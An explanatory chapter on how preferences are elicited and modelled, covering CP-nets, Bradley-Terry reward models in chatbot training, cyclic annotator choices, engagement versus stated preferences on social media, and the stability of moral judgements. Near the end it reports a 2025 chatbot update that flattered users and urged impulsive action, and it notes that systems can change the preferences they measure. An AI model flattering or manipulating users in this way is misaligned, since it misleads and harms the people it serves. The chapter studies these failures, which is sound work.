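Allen and colleagues (2015) design an experiment to test whether people's preferences fit a given mathematical model, and use it to show how difficult such a test is. They list computational, conceptual, ethical, mathematical, psychological and statistical hurdles.

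In the meal example, a person who chose 20 times from every pair of the eight menus, as in the experiments on Tversky's gambles, would make 560 choices. With five features instead of three, there would be 32 menus and 496 pairs, which would require 9,920 choices per person. Researchers could reduce this to 1,600 by using only pairs that differ in one feature, which are enough to work out which CP-net a person has, if any. But this would leave the longer chains of rules untested, and those matter most in practice because options usually differ in several ways.

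When a study repeats similar choices, someone who has just chosen fish ten times may want a change, and this taste for variety looks like inconsistency if the model assumes a fixed ranking. Having people eat one of the meals they choose would give them a reason to answer honestly, but the researchers would have to exclude people with some allergies. The remaining participants' choices might depend less on ingredients than those of the full group.

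The most useful experiment would separate the possible causes of failure. Some participants could draw a net, while others answered simple questions about one feature at a time, from which the researchers would build a net. Both groups would then choose between the same menus. If only the nets that people drew predicted badly, the drawing method would be at fault. If both kinds predicted badly, even after allowing for how often people contradict themselves, CP-nets would be the wrong model for these choices. The researchers would have to set the rules for excluding answers before the experiment and report the results with and without the exclusions.

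### What prediction and experiment can establish

Predicting choices it has not seen is a real test of a preference model, and for some purposes it is the only test needed. A vendor who will keep selling the same sandwiches to the same customers has little reason to care whether they buy fish because they love it or because they hate mayonnaise. Records of past choices are also large and cheap to obtain, and people made those choices for their own reasons, with their own money.

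With enough data, a researcher could also do without most of the theory. A model that gives every menu its own score can represent any ranking of the eight menus, including that of the diner who wants the wine to suit the food. But it gives no information about a menu that nobody has chosen or rejected, and with ten features there are 1,024 menus. A model that adds up a score for each feature needs far less data, but it cannot represent even the first diner, who prefers white wine with fish and red with meat, because it must score one wine higher than the other whatever the main course. CP-nets are a compromise between the two. The diner's rules determined which menu was better in 22 of the 28 pairs, including pairs the diner had never considered, but they also excluded some reasonable rankings. With large data sets, researchers can relax such assumptions and find out which ones reduce accuracy.

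A model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how predictable people are. If someone errs at random in 10% of their choices, even a model that knew their true preferences would predict only 90% of those choices correctly, so an accuracy of 88% would be close to the best possible. If the same person never erred, 88% would mean the model was missing something. Sales records seldom show how often people err, because shops rarely make the same person the same offer twice under the same conditions.

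Models can also predict choices equally well but imply different preferences. Birnbaum's two invented people chose each option at about the same rates as each other, although one always followed a ranking and the other always chose in a cycle. For both, the best possible prediction for any single pair would be right about two thirds of the time. Telling them apart would require asking each person about all three pairs together, as an experiment can, rather than collecting more single choices.

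The two kinds of evidence work best together. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox et al. compared two accounts of how people judge short stretches of an AI system's behaviour. One is that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward, and the other is that they prefer the stretch that departs less from the best possible course of action. Suppose one clip shows a delivery vehicle driving towards its destination and another shows it driving away, using the same amount of fuel. If neither clip shows it arriving, the first account predicts no preference between them, while the second predicts that people will prefer the clip where it drives towards its destination. Knox et al. found that the second account better predicted the preferences they collected, and they could run this test because they had chosen what to ask.

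Experiments also have weaknesses. Researchers often choose options that they expect to produce an effect, as Tversky did with his gambles, and then cannot say how common the effect is elsewhere. The warning about changes of context applies to experiments as much as to old data, because a laboratory is a different context from a shop or restaurant. If people partly form their preferences while answering, as Slovic argued, even a careful experiment may measure preferences that people have only in that experiment.

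The sandwich vendor could reduce this problem by experimenting on real orders. On a few randomly chosen days, the robot could offer a subscriber two sandwiches that differ only in the mayonnaise. The choices would come from the setting where the vendor will use the model, and because the days are random, the weather and the rest of the menu would be unlikely to explain them. Subscribers would sometimes get a worse lunch than the robot could have brought, so the vendor should ask for their consent first. Those who agree may have different tastes from those who refuse, and the vendor would still know little about what the second group wants.

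## What a learning system recovers when choices fit no single ordering

Chatbot developers build preference models on a large scale. They ask people to compare answers, score the answers to fit those comparisons as closely as possible, and train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. This procedure produces scores even if the comparisons fit no single ordering, but the scores can then misrepresent the preferences of everyone who took part.

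### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the usual stages of training:

1. The model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text.
2. It learns to imitate answers that experts have written to sample questions.
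3. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same question. For example, a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology and a new deadline, and the other suggests saying "you were busy".
4. Developers fit a reward model, which can score any answer. They choose the scores that make the annotators' choices as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula.
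5. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The last stage includes a penalty for moving far from the model's earlier behaviour, because training might otherwise find answers that score well without being good. If this stage works perfectly, the chance of giving answer a becomes

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / K

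Here π₀(a) is the chance of answer a before this stage, r(a) is its score, β is the strength of the penalty, and K makes the chances add up to 1. Suppose two answers start equally likely and β is 0.5. If one scores 1 point higher, it ends up exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

A popular variant called direct preference optimisation needs no separate reward model. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain, the formula above can be rearranged to give the score in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

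r(a) = β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) + β ln K

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels in Bradley-Terry, which uses only differences between scores. Developers can therefore adjust the language model directly until its probabilities fit the comparisons. This saves a step, but it still assumes that one score per answer can explain the choices.

### Three annotators and one score

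Suppose three annotators rank answers x, y and z differently, and each of them compares all three pairs without making a mistake.

| Annotator's ranking | x or y? | y or z? | z or x? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x | y | x |
| y, z, x | y | y | z |
| z, x, y | x | z | z |
| **Majority** | x | y | z |

Annotators split two to one on every pair of answers, and the majorities form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. A Bradley-Terry model fits best when it predicts as many wins for each answer as the answer actually had. Each answer won three of its six comparisons, and only equal scores predict that. The reward model therefore gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every pair, although the annotators split 67% to 33% each time.

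Annotators who tossed coins would produce the same scores, so the scores don't reflect the three annotators' firm opinions. Training then doesn't favour any of the answers, and by the formula for π(a), their relative chances stay the same. If the language model already gave x most of the time, it will continue to, even though two of the three annotators prefer z to x.

Now suppose all nine comparisons came from one person, who went through the three pairs three times. Twice they chose x over y, y over z and z over x, and once they reversed all three choices. Every pair again splits two to one, so the pooled data are identical to those from the three annotators, but this person's choices did not fit a ranking in any round. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would need to know which choices came from the same person in the same round, but a typical record contains only the question, the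 preferred answer and the rejected one.

### What the scores mean when the model is wrong

Developers rarely check whether Bradley-Terry is true of their annotators before they fit it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what they get if it is not. With enough data, the fit converges to the closest approximation to the real choice rates that any set of scores allows. If a share p of people choose one answer over another and the model predicts q, the distance for that pair is

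p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In the three-annotator example, p is 2/3 and q is 1/2, so the distance is 0.057 for each pair. No other scores give a lower average.

The average counts each pair as often as it appears in the data, so the scores also depend on which pairs the developer chose to compare. Suppose the developer collects twice as many comparisons of x with y as of each other pair, and the annotators keep their rankings. The best scores are now about 0.13 for x, 0 for z and −0.13 for y. The reward model ranks x first and predicts that 53% of people will prefer x to z, but only 33% do. Doubling the comparisons of y with z instead would put y first, and doubling those of z with x would put z first, so in this example the developer's choice of pairs determines which answer the chatbot learns to favour.

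Bradley-Terry can also fit well because of how developers construct the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it fits exactly whenever the winning and losing answers to a question are independent of each other. A developer could arrange this by always taking the "good" answer from one source and the "bad" answer from another. The perfect fit would then be no evidence that people have a single ranking.

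Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a simple test of whether one score per answer can fit. Take the logarithm of the odds for each pair and add them up around a cycle. If scores explain the choices, each logarithm is a difference between two scores, and the sum must be zero:

(u_x − u_y) + (u_y − u_z) + (u_z − u_x) = 0

With the three annotators, the odds are 2 to 1 for each pair, so the log-odds around the cycle sum to 3 × 0.69 = 2.08. No scores can fit, because differences between scores around a cycle always sum to zero.

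Bradley-Terry can rank answers incorrectly even when the majority preferences form a consistent ranking. In an example from Xing, answer A is better than B, and B is better than C, but annotators notice some differences more easily than others. With one choice of numbers, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, so the majorities rank A first. But if every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their share of wins. B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so training would push the chatbot towards B.

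Xing suggests that this could easily happen with AI systems. Two answers may split annotators almost evenly because they are about equally good, or because one contains a serious error that few annotators notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in quality, and adding more annotators who miss the same error will not change that.

### Why pairs cannot identify types of annotator

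A developer might hope to discover that the annotators fall into groups and fit a separate score for each group. Raheja and Pochhi report a theoretical result that pairwise comparisons are not enough for this, and that annotators must rank at least three answers. A small example shows the difficulty:

- In one population, half the people rank the answers x, y, z, and the other half rank them z, y, x.
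- In another population, half rank them y, x, z, and the other half rank them z, x, y.

In both populations, every pair splits 50–50, so a developer cannot tell them apart from pooled comparisons, however many there are. The difference matters because everyone in one population ranks y in the middle, which makes it a natural compromise, while everyone in the other ranks x there. A developer would see this if people ranked all three answers. Recording all three comparisons from each person would also reveal the rankings, provided that people made no mistakes.

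Researchers can still estimate groups from pairwise data if they make further assumptions. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) assume that choices come from several rankings, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores, plus some guessing. They applied this model to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit, and found three components. Choices in the largest, with 59% of the weight, mostly protect children and pregnant women. Choices in the second, with 26%, mostly protect high-status people such as doctors and executives. The remaining 15% has no such simple description.

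When Chawla and colleagues simulated data that met their assumptions, the method recovered up to four components well. Real annotators may not meet those assumptions, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that no independent evidence confirms the components. The 59% figure for the protective view is a share of comparisons, not of people, and one person could contribute to several components.

### Wrong assumptions about choice, and errors that choices cannot reveal

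Even if all annotators had the same ranking, the developer could still be wrong about how people turn a ranking into choices. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out the usual assumptions that each answer has a fixed true value and that choices vary only because annotators have biases that follow a particular distribution.

Suppose instead that everyone ranks the answers x, y, z but picks the wrong one 10% of the time, whichever pair they see. Bradley-Terry requires fewer errors when answers are further apart. The best fit predicts that people will choose x over y 84% of the time and x over z 96% of the time, when the true figure is 90% for both. The fitted ranking is right, but the sizes of the gaps are wrong, and training uses those sizes. A developer can detect such a problem by comparing predictions with choices and fix it by using a better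 model of choice, as Knox et al. did with their clips of a delivery vehicle.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that we cannot separate a person's preferences from their errors using behaviour alone. Someone who always picks x over y may like x better and choose well, or like y better and always choose badly. Both explanations predict the same choices, so we cannot tell which is right by observing more of them. We reject the second because we assume people are usually competent at getting what they want, and that assumption does not come from the choices.

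Xing proves a version of this for comparisons. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing x over y are

η + β(R_x − R_y)

where R_x and R_y are the values annotators would give the answers after careful thought, β measures how much attention they pay to the difference (it has nothing to do with the training penalty), and η is a bias towards one answer for some other reason, such as its format. Suppose two thirds of annotators choose x, so that the log odds are 0.69. Perhaps x is better by 0.69, annotators pay full attention (β = 1) and there is no bias. Or perhaps y is better by 1, and a bias of 1.69 towards x outweighs it. Both explanations fit perfectly. More generally, for any values one cares to assign to the answers, some set of biases will reproduce all the choices.

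Developers therefore need another kind of evidence. For questions with a known correct answer, they can count the errors directly. Response times may help show which comparisons people found hard, but developers must then assume how speed relates to preference. They can also show annotators what they missed and let them reconsider, but annotators who revise their answers may be forming a preference rather than correcting a mistake.

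### How often annotators choose in cycles

It is hard to measure how often people's comparisons of AI answers form cycles, because this requires comparisons of all three pairs from the same three answers, preferably by the same person. Much of the available data cannot show a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Most of these preferences come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the dataset treats a comment as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. Each comment has only one score, so these preferences cannot form cycles, whatever the readers thought.

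The best evidence from people is Xing's analysis of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Xing found a larger cyclic component in the log odds than sampling noise would produce, so no single set of scores can explain the votes. This does not mean that the voters have cyclic preferences. In Xing's example with A, B and C, the cyclic component is large (0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0), but the majorities all fit one ranking. The votes also come from many people, whose disagreements could produce the same result.

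AI judges, language models that developers use in place of human annotators, can also make cyclic choices. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, tested one on 100 questions and found frequent cycles when it compared many answers to the same question. Cycles were less frequent, but still occurred, when it assessed one checklist item at a time. This fits Tversky's idea that cycles arise when a chooser has to combine several attributes.

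Some cycles in AI judgments are plainly mistakes. Chawla and colleagues had seven language models compare the populations of 50 American cities, and the choices were more inconsistent than a single ranking with independent noise would produce. One model's choices looked like a mixture of rankings, with Denver third in some and 41st in another. Cycles like these come from confusion about facts, so they are weak evidence of how often people have cyclic preferences.

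Researchers who model cyclic preferences for AI often cite older evidence. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) both cite Tversky's 1969 experiment with gambles, although later experiments with similar gambles found very few people who repeated a cycle. If annotators behave like the participants in those later experiments, most cycles in pooled data will come from disagreement between annotators. But the answers that annotators compare differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else, which could make cycles in one person's choices more common than they are with gambles. Testing this would require the same annotators to compare the same answers repeatedly.

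### Cleaning the data and keeping one score

The simplest response is to treat the inconsistency as a fault in the data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million comparisons, kept 26 million after checking, and trained eight reward models on them using only the Bradley-Terry model. In the early rounds, human annotators followed written guidelines for each comparison, searched the web to check facts, and had a language model run any code. AI judges then labelled further comparisons, using the human labels as examples. In the final stage, software did all the checking.

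One of the new models, with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, while an earlier open model with 70 billion averaged 73.8. The smallest new model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 70.9, almost as much as an earlier one with 27 billion. Liu and colleagues also compared several earlier reward models built on the same language model and found that those with modified training formulas did worse on average than the original. Better data seem to have helped much more than changing the formula.

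Good benchmark results for a single-score model do not show that people share one ranking, because several of the benchmarks test for correct answers, on which a single score should do well. On the benchmark of real human preferences, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.6, up from 64.2 for the best earlier open models. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from errors and how much from disagreement that no single score could capture. If the three annotators' comparisons were the benchmark, the best possible single ranking would be right 56% of the time, while someone who knew the majority choice for each pair would be right 67% of the time.

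Cleaning can also remove the disagreement itself. In the final stage, Liu and colleagues kept comparisons without further checks if their best reward model confidently agreed with them, which favours data that fit the existing scores. With the three annotators, no way of cleaning is neutral, because the overall winner depends on who is deleted. Deleting the annotator who ranks z first makes y the winner, deleting the one who ranks x first makes z the winner, and deleting the one who ranks y first makes x the winner. Each remaining data set looks more consistent than the original, and each would train a different chatbot.

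### Modelling cycles and seeking an equilibrium

Other researchers accept the cycle in people's choices and change the chatbot's goal. Since no single answer beats all the others, they look for a mixture of answers that no rival could beat on average.

Imagine that two chatbots answer the same question, and a randomly chosen annotator picks the answer they prefer, or tosses a coin if the answers are the same. Let one chatbot give x, y and z with probabilities p_x, p_y and p_z. If its rival always gives x, the annotator prefers the first chatbot's answer with probability

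p_x/2 + p_y/3 + 2p_z/3

To have at least an even chance against a rival that always gives x, the chatbot needs p_z to be at least as large as p_y. Against one that always gives y, it needs p_x to be at least as large as p_z, and against one that always gives z, it needs p_y to be at least as large as p_x. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the chatbot should give each answer one third of the time. If its rival does the same, neither can improve its chances by changing its behaviour alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

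If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. In Xing's example that answer is A, although B has a higher Bradley-Terry score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such an answer always exists when the majority preferences contain no cycle. One can also exist when there is a cycle, as long as the cycle includes only answers that lose to it.

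The equilibrium is not very satisfying for the three annotators, however. Each gets their favourite answer a third of the time and their least favourite a third of the time. If the developer could tell them apart, the chatbot could give each their favourite every time. No such improvement would be possible if the same comparisons came from one person with cyclic preferences. The equilibrium is the same in both cases because it depends only on the pooled choice rates.

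To find an equilibrium in practice, developers need a preference model that can represent cycles. Huang and colleagues add a cyclic term to Bradley-Terry. In the simplest version, each answer has a score and a position on a circle, and it gains an advantage over answers less than half a turn away in one direction, proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Three answers with equal scores, spaced a third of a turn apart, then form a cycle. If the constant of proportionality is 0.8, the log odds for each pair are 0.8 × 0.87 = 0.69, which matches the annotators' two-to-one splits. The model also avoids comparing every pair of answers separately, which would take a lot of work with many answers.

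Huang and colleagues tested their model on a benchmark that mostly requires a preference model to pick the best of four answers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced the earlier cyclic model in this comparison.

| Underlying language model | Bradley-Terry | Earlier cyclic model (better version) | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

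These gains are small. In another version of the larger model, accuracy rose by 0.4 and 0.6 points when two features meant to improve it were removed, so part of the 0.9-point gain could be luck. A model can also pick the best answer without reproducing cycles. Huang and colleagues tested cycles directly, but with artificial data constructed to contain them.

The researchers then used the preference models to train a language model with 9 billion parameters and had another AI system judge its answers. Its win rate rose from 38.4% before training to 48.8% with Bradley-Terry and 52.2% with their full method. Bradley-Terry, which cannot model cycles, therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement. The full method also used a different training procedure, so the cyclic term may not explain all of the remaining gain.

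Zhang and colleagues extend the idea of an equilibrium to several criteria, such as the items on a checklist. Their method trains a chatbot to do well on whichever criterion it currently does worst on, against rivals similar to the original model. On one test of general conversation, the method raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 42.4 to 49.2, while training on a single weighted score that combined the criteria gave 42.5. On a length-corrected test of following instructions, the method scored 37.6, but a simpler version that used one overall verdict from an AI judge scored slightly higher, at 38.2. An AI judge provided all the training comparisons and AI systems also graded these tests, so the results are encouraging for developers who train on AI judgments but don't show that people would prefer the resulting chatbot.

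### Modelling the effect of the other options

Cyclic models still assume that the preference between two answers does not depend on what else the annotator sees. If annotators see several answers at once, a poor answer may act as a decoy that makes a similar but better answer more attractive, as an inferior beer can do for a better one. A developer who splits such a list into pairs will record any decoy effect as part of the better answer's value.

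*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate people's preferences from the menu's effect on their choices. Psychologists have models that explain how people compare options within a menu, but these take too long to compute for use in preference learning. The researchers built a fast approximation to one of these models and adjusted it to fit human choices that the original could not explain. On large sets of human data, the adjusted model inferred preferences significantly better than existing variants of the Bradley-Terry model. In simulations, using it to learn preferences also led to better outcomes on several practical tasks.

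The approach needs a record of every option the person saw, because data on isolated pairs contain no information about decoys. Someone must also judge what counts as a distortion. If buyers take a decoy as a hint about quality, they may have learned something, and a model that removes the decoy's effect will remove that information too. Choices alone cannot show which interpretation is right, for the same reason that they cannot separate preferences from errors.

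### Changing the question or training the annotators

One can try to get people to choose as the model assumes, instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with pairs of clips in which a vehicle moved around a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. They used the two accounts that Knox et al. had compared, one in which people prefer the clip with more points and one in which they prefer the clip with better decisions.

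The experiments tried three ways of moving people towards one account or the other:

- Showing the relevant number next to each clip made participants' choices fit the intended account significantly better in both cases. This is useful mainly as a demonstration, because a developer who could calculate the numbers would already know what people want.
- Teaching participants to calculate the number themselves also worked in both cases. When participants then had to judge clips from a different game, the training still worked for points but not for decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder calculation had tired people out.
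- Changing the question had smaller effects. Asking which path "has better immediate outcomes" instead of which one people preferred moved choices significantly towards the points account. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" moved them the intended way, but not significantly.

A new question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked which path people would prefer "to start with", hoping to make them consider where the vehicle ended up. People's choices did not become significantly more consistent with considering the vehicle's final position, but they did become more consistent with judging the quality of decisions.

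Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the experiment that displayed the numbers, so failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there was none. When participants learned to judge by points, their choices fit the points account better, but the reward functions an algorithm learned from those choices produced comparatively poor behaviour.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is a reasonable assumption in their experiments, because they told participants how many points everything was worth. People who compare a chatbot's answers aren't given point values. If they partly form their preferences while answering, as Slovic argued, a new question could change what they prefer as well as how they express it. Asking the three annotators which answer is more accurate might get them all to agree, and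 the reward model would then fit their choices perfectly. But their earlier rankings may have differed because they care about different things, and the developer would no longer be asking about those things.

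## What systems should do with the preferences they elicit

A video app may have recorded that someone watched until two in the morning, rated most of the videos poorly, and had planned to be asleep by eleven. Its developers can train it on viewing time, ratings or the stated plan, and each will produce a different app. They have to choose one, or some mixture, even if nobody knows which of the three shows what the person really wants.

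### More use with less benefit

Online platforms mostly learn what people want by watching their behaviour, such as what they click on and how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can go wrong even for a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest hoped the host would take the bowl away.

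The model splits the user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each video, the impulsive self goes on to the next one with probability p, whatever the thoughtful self wants. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stop. The thoughtful self stays interested after each video with probability q. While interested, it gets an average value of v from each video. Watching each video also means giving up W, the value of what the user could otherwise have done with the time.

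A visit therefore has two parts. The first lasts as long as the thoughtful self is interested, which is 1/(1 − q) videos on average, each with a net benefit of v − W. In the second, the thoughtful self would like to leave but the impulsive self keeps watching, for p/(1 − p) videos on average, each with a net cost of W. Adding the two parts gives

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

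If the average benefit would be negative, the thoughtful self never opens the app. Suppose that v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Videos on offer | p | q | Videos per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tempting | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Tempting | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very tempting | 0.7 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too tempting | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |
| Not tempting, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.863 | 7.3 | 3.6 |

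The third and fifth rows have the same average length, so a platform that looks only at average length can't tell them apart, although users benefit far more in the fifth. If a platform keeps making its videos more tempting, visits will get longer until the user suddenly gives up the app.

More tempting videos can also be more valuable. Suppose v is 1.5 + p. The benefit then rises from 2.5 to about 4.0 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, and falls to zero by the time p reaches 0.87. Over that whole range visits get longer, from 5 videos to about 12, so they keep lengthening after the benefit starts to fall, and the platform can't see where that happens.

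All this assumes that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's actual preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead say the person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. In that case a long visit is good for one self and bad for the other, and the model has no rule for weighing one against the other.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the person was to engage with them, for example by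 replying or lingering. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. But participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed, and reading the algorithm's selection left people feeling worse about their political opponents.

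Engagement and stated preferences conflicted for political tweets, as they can under the two-self model, but not for tweets in general. The study gives no reason to think that users would have preferred the chronological feed.

Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person rated highest among the roughly twenty they had seen. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by people on the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. That version relies on the researchers' judgement that hostility is bad as well as on what users said they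 wanted. Because each simulated feed drew on only about twenty tweets, it is hard to know what a full feed of this kind would look like.

The contrast between impulsive behaviour and thoughtful statements is too simple. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in 2024. They asked people about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but posts the algorithm promoted tended not to (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, who showed a slight match in a repeat of the study.

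The posts that people liked and reposted also matched their values fairly well. The posts they replied to did not, perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replies were rare in the study, so the evidence about them is limited. But if the pattern holds in further research, a platform could get closer to people's stated values just by changing which behaviour it counts.

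Other researchers trust behaviour more than statements. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, argue that people who know they are giving an opinion tend to give a respectable one. They may say they want to watch a nature documentary when they would rather watch a reality show. This is a fair worry about any survey, and it could explain some of the low ratings for angry political tweets. It is a weaker explanation for why people were willing to keep so many attacks on the other side. The behaviour Li and colleagues train on is also fairly deliberate, since voting for or against a Reddit comment is closer to stating an opinion than lingering on a post is.

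### Asking the same moral question on different days

Considered judgements would be easier to act on if people gave the same ones each time. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do. Participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, given details such as the years of life each would gain and how many dependents each had. They made 60 of these choices per session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the cases came up in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

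When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, people almost never changed their minds. In the four cases that divided participants, 10% to 14% of answers went against that person's more frequent choice. (The abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%.) This measure makes people look steadier than they are, because even someone who answers by flipping a coin can score no worse than 50%. In the second study's divisive cases, two answers from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time.

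Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people answered inconsistently. They took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, and they wavered most when their other choices implied that the two patients had similar claims. In the second study, they had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so they evidently didn't feel they were making a mistake when they chose.

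Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs. A hospital that learned its allocation rule from one such session would therefore have made a different decision for one pair in five if it had held the session on another day.

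Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from having too little data, not from the person changing their mind. When the researchers simulated someone who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions still agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 answers are not enough to pin down a rule. Too little data could therefore explain roughly half of the disagreement, though people's real rules may be harder to learn than the simulated one. Models of different people agreed 73% of the time, only slightly less often than models of the same person from different sessions. This comparison understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, which gave those models much more data.

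*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found much the same. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that 6% to 20% of answers changed, depending on the case. Models fitted to each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The models also tended to get worse over time for the least stable group.

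Some participants relied increasingly on the one or two details that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been getting tired, in which case the hospital should trust their earlier answers, or working out what they thought, in which case it should trust the later ones. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

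Another proposal, from *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), is to ask people repeatedly over time, so that the rule reflects deeply held views and not passing ones. This is clearly better than asking once, though a person can make the same mistake each time. Repeated questioning can also be a heavy burden. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten people with paralysis how they wanted an assistive robot to behave. A full set of comparisons would have taken 153 questions, and after half an hour participants had answered about 41. Describing what they wanted in their own words took about six minutes, but a language model then had to interpret their descriptions.

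More data will not remove the close cases. In one of the divisive cases, 53% of answers favoured the first patient. A rule that always follows the majority would give that patient the kidney every time, although the people whose answers shaped the rule were almost evenly split and often changed their own answers. Someone indifferent between two patients can reasonably pick either, but the choice matters to the patients. It would be more honest to have the rule report a tie and leave the decision to a doctor, a waiting list or a lottery.

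### When users liked an over-agreeable chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and gives its account of what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the ratings in particular probably increased flattery because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the ratings.

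Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. It released the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement, unlike the time people spend on a feed, but it isn't enough for developers to replace clicks with ratings. Someone may sincerely like an answer that tells them to quit their job, and think differently a month later. In its statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with advice that turns out badly, but less with flattery that people go on enjoying.

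### Changing the preferences that a system measures

A system designed to satisfy people's preferences can do so by providing what they already want or by changing their preferences to match what it provides. Developers can't distinguish the two if they measure only satisfaction at the end.

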